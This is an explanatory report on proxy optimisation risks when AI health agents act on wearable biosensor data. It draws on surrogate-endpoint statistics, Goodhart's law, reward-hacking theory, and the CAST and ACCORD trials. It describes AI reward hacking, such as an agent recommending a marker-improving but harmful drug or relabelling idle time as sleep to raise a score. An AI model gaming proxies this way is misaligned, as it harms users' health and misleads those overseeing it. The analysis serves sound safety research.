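# Proxy optimization risks when AI health agents act on continuous biosensor data

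## AI health agents and the measurements they act on

A health agent is an AI system that reads a person's health data over time and uses it to advise, refer, order or adjust something. Much of this data now comes from biosensors in watches, rings and skin patches, which measure continuously or very often. The agent works on quantities that a sensor can supply, such as heart rhythm, a sleep score or glucose, but its user wants a longer and better life, which no sensor measures. Medicine has a long record of treatments that improved a measurement but left patients no better off, or worse off, and of screening programmes that found disease without helping the people who had it.

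Oura, which makes a sensor ring, already sells a service of this kind. If the ring records a sudden overnight rise in resting heart rate, the app might show an alert from its Health Radar feature in the morning. According to Oura, the wearer can then tap "Connect to Care" and ask a medical AI from Counsel Health, a primary care company, about it. For $159 a year, the wearer can also message a Counsel doctor, who can join within minutes and sees the ring's data and the conversation with the AI.

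### From signal to action

Biosensor data goes through four steps between the skin and the doctor: a raw signal, a derived score, an interpretation and an action. Only the first step is mostly measurement. An optical sensor records light returning from the blood vessels under the skin, and a motion sensor records movement. Software turns these into a pulse rate and a step count, which anyone can check by counting. Some of these values may still be estimates. Thng (2026) writes for Google in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* that the company's sensor model can "fill in the blanks" when a device misses a beat or captures incomplete data.

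Derived scores come from models, and some of them stand a long way from anything the device senses. Insulin resistance is a good example. The term describes a body that needs more and more insulin to keep glucose down, often years before type 2 diabetes. The reference test, the clamp, is expensive and slow, and only research facilities perform it. Clinics use a formula named HOMA-IR instead:

HOMA-IR = fasting insulin (µU/ml) × fasting glucose (mg/dL) / 405

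In *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* (2025), Metwally, Heydari and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, trained models to predict HOMA-IR, a score calculated from fasting insulin and fasting glucose. The models used Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, body mass index, age and routine blood tests from 1,165 people. The team set the cut-off for insulin resistance at 2.9, the score of a person with fasting insulin of 12 µU/mL and fasting glucose of 98 mg/dL, although other researchers put it anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. HOMA-IR itself approximates a laboratory test of insulin resistance, which raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, so the models' predictions are an indirect measure of that risk.

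With all of those inputs, the model explained about half of the variation in HOMA-IR. It correctly identified 76% of the insulin-resistant participants (sensitivity) and 84% of the others (specificity). The watch data were less informative than the other inputs. Resting heart rate correlated with HOMA-IR at 0.27 and daily steps at −0.25, compared with 0.57 for a blood glucose test. *Smartwatch data can be used to assess early diabetes risk*, in Science News, likewise reported that clinical and demographic inputs predicted insulin resistance better than the watch's signals. Google's consumer feature works without a blood sample and runs on a newer sensor model, so the 76% and 84% figures do not apply to it.

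A large language model usually interprets the score and explains it in sentences. Metwally and colleagues attached one to their predictor to explain the result and recommend changes. A model that explains a number fluently may still be poor at inferring the person's state. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HiMe*, built an open-source agent that runs the whole chain on the user's own hardware. A statistical rule that needs little computing power monitors the stream and triggers a language model when something unusual appears, and the agent sends the model's finding to the phone and watch. The best language model they tried answered 94% of questions about the recorded numbers correctly, but it scored only 14.6% when it had to infer from the sensor data how tired, ready or stressed the wearers had said they felt. No model scored above 46% on that task.

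The last step is action, which requires an objective. The objective is the quantity, along with its limits, that the system uses to choose its actions or that its developers use to score them.

### What the numbers stand for

A clinical outcome is something a patient feels or undergoes, such as a stroke, disability, symptoms or death. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system is set to improve in place of the outcome that matters. Medical trials often use a kind of proxy called a surrogate endpoint, a marker that replaces a clinical outcome because it changes sooner or costs less to observe. For example, a trial might count a fall in blood pressure as success instead of waiting to count strokes. Predicted HOMA-IR is also a proxy, and it becomes risky when somebody tries to lower it.

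Proxies are also used to decide who counts as ill, which can lead to two easily confused errors. A false positive is an alert or test result that indicates a condition the person does not have. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. In the Google study, 300 of the 1,165 participants had a HOMA-IR above 2.9. A model with the accuracy given above would flag about 228 of them and miss 72. It would also produce false positives for about 138 of the other 865 participants, which a blood test would reveal.

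Overdiagnosis can occur only among the 228 people whose alerts are correct. Some of them would never have developed diabetes or suffered any other harm from insulin resistance, so a diagnosis brings them worry, appointments and perhaps drugs without any benefit. No blood test can identify these people, because nobody knows what would have happened to a particular person without the diagnosis. Researchers have to estimate their number by comparing groups. A more accurate sensor reduces false positives but not overdiagnosis, which it may increase by detecting milder cases.

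### Four degrees of action

Health agents differ in how much they do with a result before a human being steps in.

| Degree | What the system does | Who takes the next step | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying | Reports a change or a possible condition | The wearer | Apple's hypertension notifications; Google's Health Guardian trends |
| Advising | Explains the result and recommends behaviour or a consultation | The wearer | Google Health Coach; Oura Advisor; Counsel's medical AI |
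| Triggering tests or prescriptions | Starts a chain that leads to an order, a referral or a drug | A clinician, who approves or refuses | Counsel's doctors inside the Oura app |
| Adjusting treatment | Changes a dose or a device setting | Nobody, unless someone intervenes | Automated insulin pumps |

Google's Health Guardian is a set of background monitoring features. *Our new health and safety tools are live* (Sridharan Weaver, 2026) announced their release on 24 September 2026. They are free on the Pixel Watch 3 and later models, but Fitbit Air owners have to pay, according to *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* (Mehta, 2026). Three of the features estimate trends in insulin resistance, blood pressure and breathing during sleep, which the app presents in monthly summaries. The blood pressure feature infers the trend from a month of pulse and motion patterns,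 without a cuff.

Google's description of the features is hard to reconcile with its fine print. Cooper (2026), in *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure*, reported Google's claim that the tools can act as an early warning system for diabetes. In the footnotes to Thng's announcement, Google states that the insulin feature is "not a prescreener for diabetes" and that nobody should use it to alter medication. Few wearers will see much difference between an early warning and a prescreen. Google Health Coach, a paid AI assistant in the same app, goes beyond notifications by explaining the trends and suggesting changes in diet, sleep and movement. However, technology journalist Boxall (2026), in the critical account *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, observes that such assistants will always tell the user to consult a medical professional.

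One Health Guardian feature goes further by letting a Pixel Watch, in some European countries, call emergency services itself when it detects a dangerous fall in blood oxygen and the wearer does not respond. The feature doesn't fit the scale exactly, because the watch doesn't order a test or a drug, but it does act on a sensor reading without a human decision. Google warns that several factors, including wrist tattoos and disordered breathing during sleep, can make a false trigger more likely.

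Apple's clearest case of acting on a modelled quantity is the hypertension notification on its watches. 9to5Google explains that the software examines how blood vessels respond to heartbeats over 30 days and looks for patterns associated with high blood pressure. The watch alerts the wearer to a pattern but never displays a blood pressure reading. Researchers at University of Utah Health (2026) caution that the absence of an alert could falsely reassure people and discourage them from having their blood pressure measured with a cuff. They advise clinicians to confirm any alert with a cuff before making a diagnosis.

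Oura comes closest to treatment. Its conversational assistant, Oura Advisor, can combine daily sensor data with the user's medical records, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, according to a company statement published by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. Users can also consult doctors through Counsel. In one Oura testimonial, a 68-year-old woman got food poisoning the day before a scheduled injection of a GLP-1 drug. Oura Advisor directed her to Counsel, where a doctor took her history, reviewed her ring data and told her to delay the dose. Oura states that the medical AI gathers context and offers initial advice but does not replace clinical judgment.

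On 10 November 2026, Oura said it planned to buy Counsel for $625 million in cash (Reuter, 2026, *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy*). Oura intends to offer its six million members triage, diagnostic evaluation, prescriptions and specialist referrals in its app (Pennic, 2026, *Oura Acquires Counsel Health for $625M*). One company would then own the sensor, the alert, the AI that explains the alert and the practice that treats the patient.

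Most of these products advise rather than treat, but the industry's ambitions go further. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that a wearables executive spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors" at a health technology conference. Counsel describes its goal as an "autonomous, longitudinal care model" in *Introducing a new era of care* (Alagappan, 2026), which announces the company's partnership with Oura.

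### Where optimization enters

Training can lead a system to optimize a proxy even if nobody designed it to. Google's insulin resistance predictor was trained first to represent sensor data and then to match HOMA-IR values, so its training favoured accurate prediction and contained no term for anybody's health. But developers commonly use reinforcement learning to shape the language models that give advice. This method trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A model rewarded with user ratings learns to give advice that people rate highly, and one rewarded with next month's sleep score learns to raise sleep scores. Neither Google nor Oura discloses in its product announcement which reward, if any, shaped its assistant. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025), which describes a research prototype, reports benchmark tests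 and ratings by users and experts, but no clinical outcomes.

Company targets can have the same effect without any training. Staff decide how large a change must be before the app sends an alert, and where the button that leads to a doctor appears. In the announcement, Alagappan promises Counsel's business partners less unnecessary use of care, lower costs and more engagement from members. The first two aims favour fewer referrals, while the third favours more contact and probably more alerts. Oura's pricing also creates mixed incentives. Of the $159 annual fee, $76.50 goes to Counsel's medical group for physician visits. A flat fee removes the usual reason to bill for one more appointment, but the plan renews every year until the member cancels, so both companies still have a financial reason to discourage cancellation. Medicare will soon add its own targets, as Counsel is to join a federal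 chronic-care programme in early 2027, in collaboration with Oura (Counsel Health, 2026).

Wearers can also optimize for the measurements. Someone who checks a sleep score every morning may start going to bed for the sake of the score, or worry about a bad night that had no other consequence. Boxall wore several devices at once, and the data prompted several doctor and emergency room appointments over one month. Doctors, nurses and a paramedic dismissed the readings as unreliable, ran their own tests and found nothing wrong. Boxall considers the check-up a good thing but wonders whether constant data drew too much attention to small changes. One person's experience cannot show which effect is more common, but it does show that sensor data can lead to medical tests without any AI having been trained on a bad reward.

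Researchers therefore need to establish whether people have better clinical outcomes when a health agent acts on their biosensor data to improve a proxy than they would have under ordinary care, after subtracting the harm from additional alerts, tests and treatment. They also need to establish whether the answer changes as the agent moves from notifying people to adjusting their treatment.

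## Why improving a measurement can fail to improve health

Biostatisticians and AI researchers have separately worked out how an action can improve a proxy and still leave people worse off. Biostatisticians took up the problem in the 1980s to learn when a trial could rely on a surrogate endpoint. AI researchers took it up because reinforcement learning often produced systems that earned their reward in ways their designers had not intended. The two fields still use different terms, although some recent AI papers, such as *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), cite work from both.

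### Prentice's criteria

In the late 1980s, researchers usually accepted a marker as a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome and made biological sense. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether treatments affect the marker differently must also be a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

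To turn this into something researchers could check, Prentice wrote conditions on the rate at which the outcome occurs. Let x be the treatment a person receives and S(t) the history of the marker up to time t. Let λ(t) be the rate at which an outcome such as stroke occurs at time t among people who have not yet had one. The two main conditions are:

Capture: λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

Prognosis: λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

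The capture condition means that the marker reflects the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once a doctor knows the marker's history, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the estimate of the patient's risk. The prognosis condition only requires the marker to carry some information about risk. Prentice also excluded treatments whose effects on the marker cancel out exactly in the average risk. Later writers often list four criteria instead. In the version in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the marker, the outcome depends on the marker, and the marker accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

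A measurement that captures a treatment's full effect on health is hard to find. For example, a cancer trial might use tumour shrinkage in place of survival. If one of the drugs can kill patients through side effects unrelated to the tumour, two patients whose tumours shrank equally will face different risks depending on which drug they took.

The condition also means that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might replace heart disease as the outcome in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. A trial compares a few treatments chosen in advance, but a health agent might choose among exercise plans, bedtimes, diets, supplements and drug doses, so a marker such as resting heart rate would have to capture the effects of all of them.

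Prentice's longest example was breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a possible replacement for death from breast cancer as the outcome measured. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis face almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that the diagnosis carries the same risk for screened and unscreened women. These requirements conflict. Watches that detect atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, could have a similar problem. If a watch detects brief episodes that no clinic would have seen, an AF diagnosis may mean a lower stroke risk for its wearers than for other patients, and the number of diagnoses would then be a poor guide to the number of strokes.

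Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints, and cited a large prevention trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) noted that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and match his definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

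### The surrogate paradox

When a marker fails to capture a treatment's effects, a trial that relies on it may overstate the benefit or even get the direction of the effect wrong. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) named one such case the "surrogate paradox": a treatment raises the marker, and a higher marker improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Others use the term more loosely, requiring only that the marker and the outcome be associated, not that one affect the other.

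One causal diagram that allows this contains a bypass:

treatment → marker → outcome

treatment → outcome

Suppose the effects simply add up. The treatment changes the marker by a, each unit of the marker changes health by b, and all other routes together change health by c. The total effect on health is then:

total effect = a × b + c

If a drug improves the marker by 10 units and each unit adds 0.2 points of health, the drug adds 2 points through the marker. If its side effects reduce health by 3 points, the patient ends up 1 point worse off, but someone looking only at the marker would see a 10-unit improvement.

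In another diagram, the marker and the outcome have a common cause:

treatment → marker ← fitness → outcome

Fit people tend to have a low resting heart rate and to live longer. Low heart rate and long life would be correlated even if a slow heartbeat had no effect on health. A drug that slows the heart does not make its user fitter, so the low reading no longer indicates fitness. If the slower heartbeat has no benefit of its own, any harmful side effect leaves the user worse off.

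The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a set of such diagrams that the statisticians Fleming and DeMets drew in 1996. They include the easily overlooked case in which a treatment works but the marker does not respond to it. A vaccine, for instance, may protect its recipient for years but raise their overnight heart rate for a day or two. An agent that scored actions by the next morning's reading would count the vaccine as a mistake.

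The paradox can arise even when a treatment acts only through the marker, because people differ in how their marker responds and in how much it affects their health. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that a treatment can raise the marker on average, and the marker can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment worsens the outcome on average. In a hypothetical example, 100 people with the same marker level take a drug. The marker rises by one unit in 80 of them, which gives each one extra healthy day. It falls by one unit in the other 20, for whom each unit adds ten healthy days, so they lose ten days each. On average, the marker rises by 0.6 units and each unit adds 2.8 healthy days, yet the group loses 120 healthy days overall because 80 are gained and 200 are lost.

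Statisticians have looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three, which it credits to Parast and colleagues:

- Among treated people, and likewise among untreated people, a higher marker level goes with a better chance of a good outcome.
- For every marker level, the treatment leaves at least as large a share of people above that level as there would be without it.
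- At any given marker level, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

The invented drug breaks the rule about shares, since a fifth of its users end up below everyone's starting level. Biosensor data could reveal that failure if the company compared treated and untreated users. Checking the other two rules requires data on outcomes, which a watch or ring does not collect. Even a treatment that helps on average can harm some of the people whose markers improve. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues have derived limits on how large the harmed group can be.

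### Four variants of Goodhart's law

AI researchers usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording is vague, because a measure can stop working for several reasons that call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of these reasons and argues that all four matter more as the optimizer becomes more powerful.

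**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. Whoever picks the option with the highest score picks partly for quality and partly for luck. As an invented example, take an app that tries out many bedtime routines and scores each by how much better its user sleeps afterwards:

score = true value + noise

Assume that the true values and the noise are independent, follow normal distributions centred on zero and have equal variance. The expected true value of a routine that scored s is then:

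E(true value | score = s) = s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)) = s / 2

If the best routine scored +10, its expected true value is +5. It is still the best choice, because every other routine's expected value is halved too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Using the uncorrected score does damage when the action has drawbacks. Suppose a sleeping pill also scored +10, under the same assumptions, and its side effects subtract 6 points. An app using the uncorrected score would calculate a net gain of 4, but the true expectation is a net loss of 1.

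The risk also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same model and asked how well the score still tracks the true value among the very highest scores. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If huge errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, and more common than huge true values, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing for still higher scores does harm. A loose watch produces errors like these when it reads correctly for hours and then reports a wildly wrong heart rate. For such errors, they suggest as a rough limit that choosing only from options narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive when the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, and narrower than the top 14% when it is 0.99.

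**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range in which people learned how it relates to health. For someone with diabetes and high glucose, a lower reading is usually an improvement. Once glucose falls below about 70 mg/dL, a further drop can cause confusion, seizures or worse. An agent that had learned only from high readings that lower is better would keep lowering glucose past the safe range. The sensor may also behave differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

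**Causal Goodhart** occurs when an action changes a proxy without changing what it is meant to indicate. A person's health affects resting heart rate, which affects the "readiness" score that some devices show in the morning. A drug that slows the heart raises the score without changing the person's underlying health. An agent with access to the app's settings could raise the score more directly by recording an evening on the sofa as sleep. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in language models, using a hypothetical reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A system trained on that reward would write longer answers without making them more informative, and an AI health coach could easily learn to do the same.

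**Adversarial Goodhart** involves someone with a different goal. If an insurer pays customers for walking 10,000 steps a day, some will attach the tracker to a dog. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases with the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A company can also have a different goal. If it has promised its partners engagement, as Counsel has, it would have a reason to prefer whichever health score brings people back to the app most often.

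### Reward hacking as a comparison with ordinary care

Classifying the causes of proxy failure does not establish when a failure is bad enough to count as reward hacking. An agent that optimizes a useless proxy will do badly, but this is not reward hacking, because the proxy was never any good. A mediocre result is not necessarily reward hacking either. Skalse and colleagues earlier defined "unhackable" proxies, but these turned out to be only the true reward on a different scale.

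Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solved both problems by comparing the agent with a reference policy, the ordinary way of acting. In medicine this could be usual care. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy and J(π, R) for the average true reward that a policy π collects. Reward hacking then has two parts:

correlation of R̃ and R under π_ref = r, with r > 0

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R), where π is a policy optimized for R̃

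Under this definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than ordinary behaviour did. The paper's clearest example is a traffic simulation. In normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The paper also applies the definition to other simulations, including one of insulin dosing.

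A second invented example applies the definition to biosensor data. An agent's objective is to lower its user's resting heart rate. A marker change of +4 means the heart rate fell by four beats per minute, and the health column uses an arbitrary scale on which higher is better.

| Action (all figures invented) | Change in marker | Change in health | Share of people in usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
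| No change | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Regular sleep | +2 | +2 | 33% |
| Training | +4 | +3 | 33% |
| Heart-slowing drug | +10 | −1 | 1% |

As long as the agent can recommend only sleep and training, the marker is a good guide, because training lowers the heart rate most and also does the most for health. When its developers let it recommend the drug as well, the agent, which considers only the marker, recommends the drug to everybody because it improves the marker by 10 and training improves it by 4. The effect on users' health is then −1 instead of +3. Adding the drug made the marker a bad guide, even though the sensor is as accurate as before and sleep and training still have the same effects.

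Observing usual care would have given little warning. Because so few people take the drug, the shares in the table give a correlation of 0.77 between the marker and health, which most researchers would call strong. The average change in health is +1.64 under usual care and −1 under an agent that gives everyone the drug, so this is reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

They also proved a guarantee that limits how much an agent can lose:

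true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Here both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations under that policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. In a one-off choice like this one, a policy that always takes an action with share p in usual care has D = 1/p − 1. Always recommending training gives D = 2.0. The proxy gain is 1.06 and the square-root penalty is 0.91, so the right-hand side is positive and the agent must do better than usual care. Always recommending the drug gives D = 99. The proxy gain rises to 4.38, but the penalty rises to 6.34, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. If nobody in usual care took the drug, the theorem would not apply to this policy.

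An agent that recommends more of what doctors and patients already do often is therefore safer than one that makes a rare treatment routine. But to use the formula, developers need the correlation between the proxy and true health, which they can estimate only from people whose health outcomes they know.

In a drug trial, researchers measure a marker to judge a treatment that somebody proposed for medical reasons. An optimizer instead searches its available actions for the one that moves the marker most, and that action may well be a shortcut that doesn't improve health. A marker that has worked well in trials could therefore be a poor objective for an agent.

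### How likely is harm?

This mathematics doesn't show that harm is likely. The drug in the table is harmful because its invented health effect is −1. If the effect were +4, the agent would be right to recommend the drug, and usual care would be underusing it. Real drug trials have produced cases of the paradox, but estimating how often to expect it requires comparing the number of those cases with the number in which improving the marker also improved health. The noise models also rest on strong assumptions. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, argues that it is implausible to treat the error as independent of the true value, since people worry about proxies precisely because they behave differently in different circumstances. This objection doesn't show that proxies are safe, but it does mean that the simple formula shouldn't be used to estimate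 the probability of harm.

The argument is weakest where the marker lies on the only causal path from the treatment to the outcome. In the formula for the total effect, c is then zero, so a treatment that improves the marker improves health as long as b is positive. Severe low glucose comes close to this. The brain depends on glucose, so the shortage itself causes the confusion and seizures, and a pump that stops delivering insulin when glucose is falling acts directly on the cause of the harm. A sleep score is at the opposite extreme because it combines several measurements, each with many causes, and an agent can raise it in many ways that do nothing for health. Even when a marker is on the only path, it is still necessary to check that more of it remains better throughout the range the agent will reach, and that the treatment does not move it the wrong way in the people who need it most,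 as the drug did in the group of a hundred.

Developers therefore need to measure more than correlation under ordinary conditions. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk on AI metrics, argues that they should ask whether each improvement in the proxy still brings a matching improvement in the target, and that optimization stops being useful when it no longer does. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to check this for language models, whose developers often use one model's scores in place of expensive expert judgments. The method first learns to predict the true outcome from those scores. For every new version of the system, it then measures the true outcome in a small sample and tests whether the prediction errors still average zero. This requirement is weaker than Prentice's capture condition and much easier to test, but errors in different groups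 of people can cancel out and hide harm to one of them.

Such an audit takes much longer for a health agent than for a chatbot. An expert can judge a chatbot's answer in minutes, but strokes and deaths take years to accumulate, and a small sample may contain none. A company that updates its agent every few months would receive results for versions it had long since replaced.

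## Drug trials that tested whether a better marker meant better health

For a few markers, researchers have run this slow kind of test. They randomly assigned patients to groups, changed the marker more in one group than in the other, and counted deaths and other clinical outcomes in both. In three well-known trials, more people died in the group whose marker improved more. Trials of blood pressure and cholesterol treatment had the opposite result.

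### CAST: fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the closest precedent for an AI health agent, because its marker came from a heart monitor that patients wore. Many heart attack survivors develop extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking two of these drugs, encainide or flecainide, when the trial's first results came out.

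*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US institute that sponsored the trial, reports that patients qualified if they had six or more extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder worn for at least 18 hours. Doctors then tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, looking for one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats and 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. Only patients for whom a drug did this were randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 had reached the randomized stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

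The doctors tried drugs on each patient, read the sensor and kept the drug that improved the reading, which is what an optimizing agent would do automatically. In the randomized part, patients took a drug only if it had already improved their own recording.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. They later included a few more patients and counted 63 deaths among 755 people on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival after one year at 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo.

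Watching patients for side effects would have given little warning of the extra deaths, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems. An agent that tracked both the recording and the patients' symptoms could have concluded that the drugs were working well. Seventeen patients on the drugs died of heart problems other than disturbed rhythm, mostly a new heart attack or heart failure, compared with five on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

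Comparing patients whose marker improved with patients whose marker did not would have been misleading. When the investigators made this comparison, the 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of cardiac arrest and death from arrhythmia than the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The difference was still 34% after they adjusted for other risk factors. The patients whose beats were easy to suppress were already at lower risk, but without a placebo group, a doctor could easily have concluded that suppressing the beats saved lives. A wearables company would make the same mistake if it compared users whose sleep score rose with users whose score did not, and credited its app with the difference in their health.

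Doctors relying on the marker could also have overlooked a good treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, had improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. An agent scored on reducing extra beats might have ranked beta blockers below the two drugs that increased deaths.

The investigators continued testing moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II, which they also stopped early. The sponsor's summary attributes the decision to excess deaths and cardiac arrests. PhysioNet, a public archive of heart recordings, describes the long-term result more cautiously as a trend towards excess deaths.

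CAST tested these drugs in heart attack survivors who had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial didn't cover. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the harm especially surprising because the patients' risk of dying from an arrhythmia was only moderate. But a moderate risk limits how much a treatment can help, while its side effects may be just as dangerous as they are for higher-risk patients. Most people who wear a smart ring are at much lower risk than these patients were, so they have even less to gain from a treatment with serious side effects.

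### ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR: lower glucose, more deaths

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Among people with type 2 diabetes, each additional percentage point is associated with a 12–14% higher risk of death. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Researchers randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk, whose median HbA1c was 8.1%, to a target of either below 6.0% or 7.0–7.9%.

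After a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. If the observational figures had reflected cause and effect, this gap would have meant about 12–13% fewer deaths in the intensive group. Instead, 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the death rate was 22% higher. The sponsor ended intensive treatment 17 months early. The treatment did appear to prevent some non-fatal heart attacks (3.6% of the intensive group had one, compared with 4.6% of the standard group), so it would have looked successful if only those had been counted.

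Gerstein and colleagues found no clear explanation for the deaths. The committee that reviewed the causes of death judged only one death in each group to be probably related to low glucose, although low-glucose episodes that needed medical help occurred at 3.1% a year in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group. The intensive group also took more drugs of every class and gained more weight, and doctors changed their treatment 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 in the standard group. Any of these differences, or a combination, could have been responsible. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes (2016)* reports that the groups no longer differed clearly in total deaths after longer follow-up, although the intensive group still had a 20% higher rate of cardiovascular death.

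Other trials of intensive glucose control did not repeat ACCORD's result. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients whose intensive group also reached an HbA1c of 6.4%. That group had 7% fewer deaths than its comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. ADVANCE's patients had started at 7.2%, so their doctors had to lower it less. Severe low glucose affected 2.7% of the intensive group, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. Two groups can therefore have the same HbA1c but different risks, depending on who the patients are and how their doctors lowered it.

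High blood glucose is common in intensive care, even in people without diabetes. A 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, mostly of surgical patients, found fewer deaths when staff aimed for 80–110 mg/dL, as Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* recounts, and many professional organizations then recommended tight glucose control. The NICE-SUGAR trial, reported in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009), tested a similar target in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals. Staff aimed for 81–108 mg/dL in one group and 180 mg/dL or less in the other. A computerized algorithm on a central server guided the insulin doses in both groups.

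Average glucose was 115 mg/dL in the intensive group and 144 mg/dL in the other group. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the intensive group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, a difference of one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. The algorithm did lower glucose, so the problem was probably the target doctors had chosen for it. Better software might have kept more patients within the target range, but nobody knows whether that would have saved them.

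Severe low glucose, a reading of 40 mg/dL or below, occurred in 6.8% of the intensive group and 0.5% of the other group. In a later analysis, *Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients*, patients with low glucose had a higher risk of death, and the risk rose with severity. But the association was especially strong in patients who had severe low glucose without receiving insulin, which suggests that low glucose was sometimes a sign that a patient was already dying. Finfer and colleagues concluded more generally that a trial targeting a risk factor tests a whole treatment strategy, which may have large effects beyond the risk factor.

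### Blood pressure and cholesterol: where the marker held up

The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) had a design much like ACCORD's but found a benefit. Researchers at 102 US sites enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with a high risk of cardiovascular disease but no diabetes or previous stroke. They randomly assigned each person a target of below 120 or below 140 mm Hg for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. After a year, the two groups averaged 121.4 and 136.2 mm Hg.

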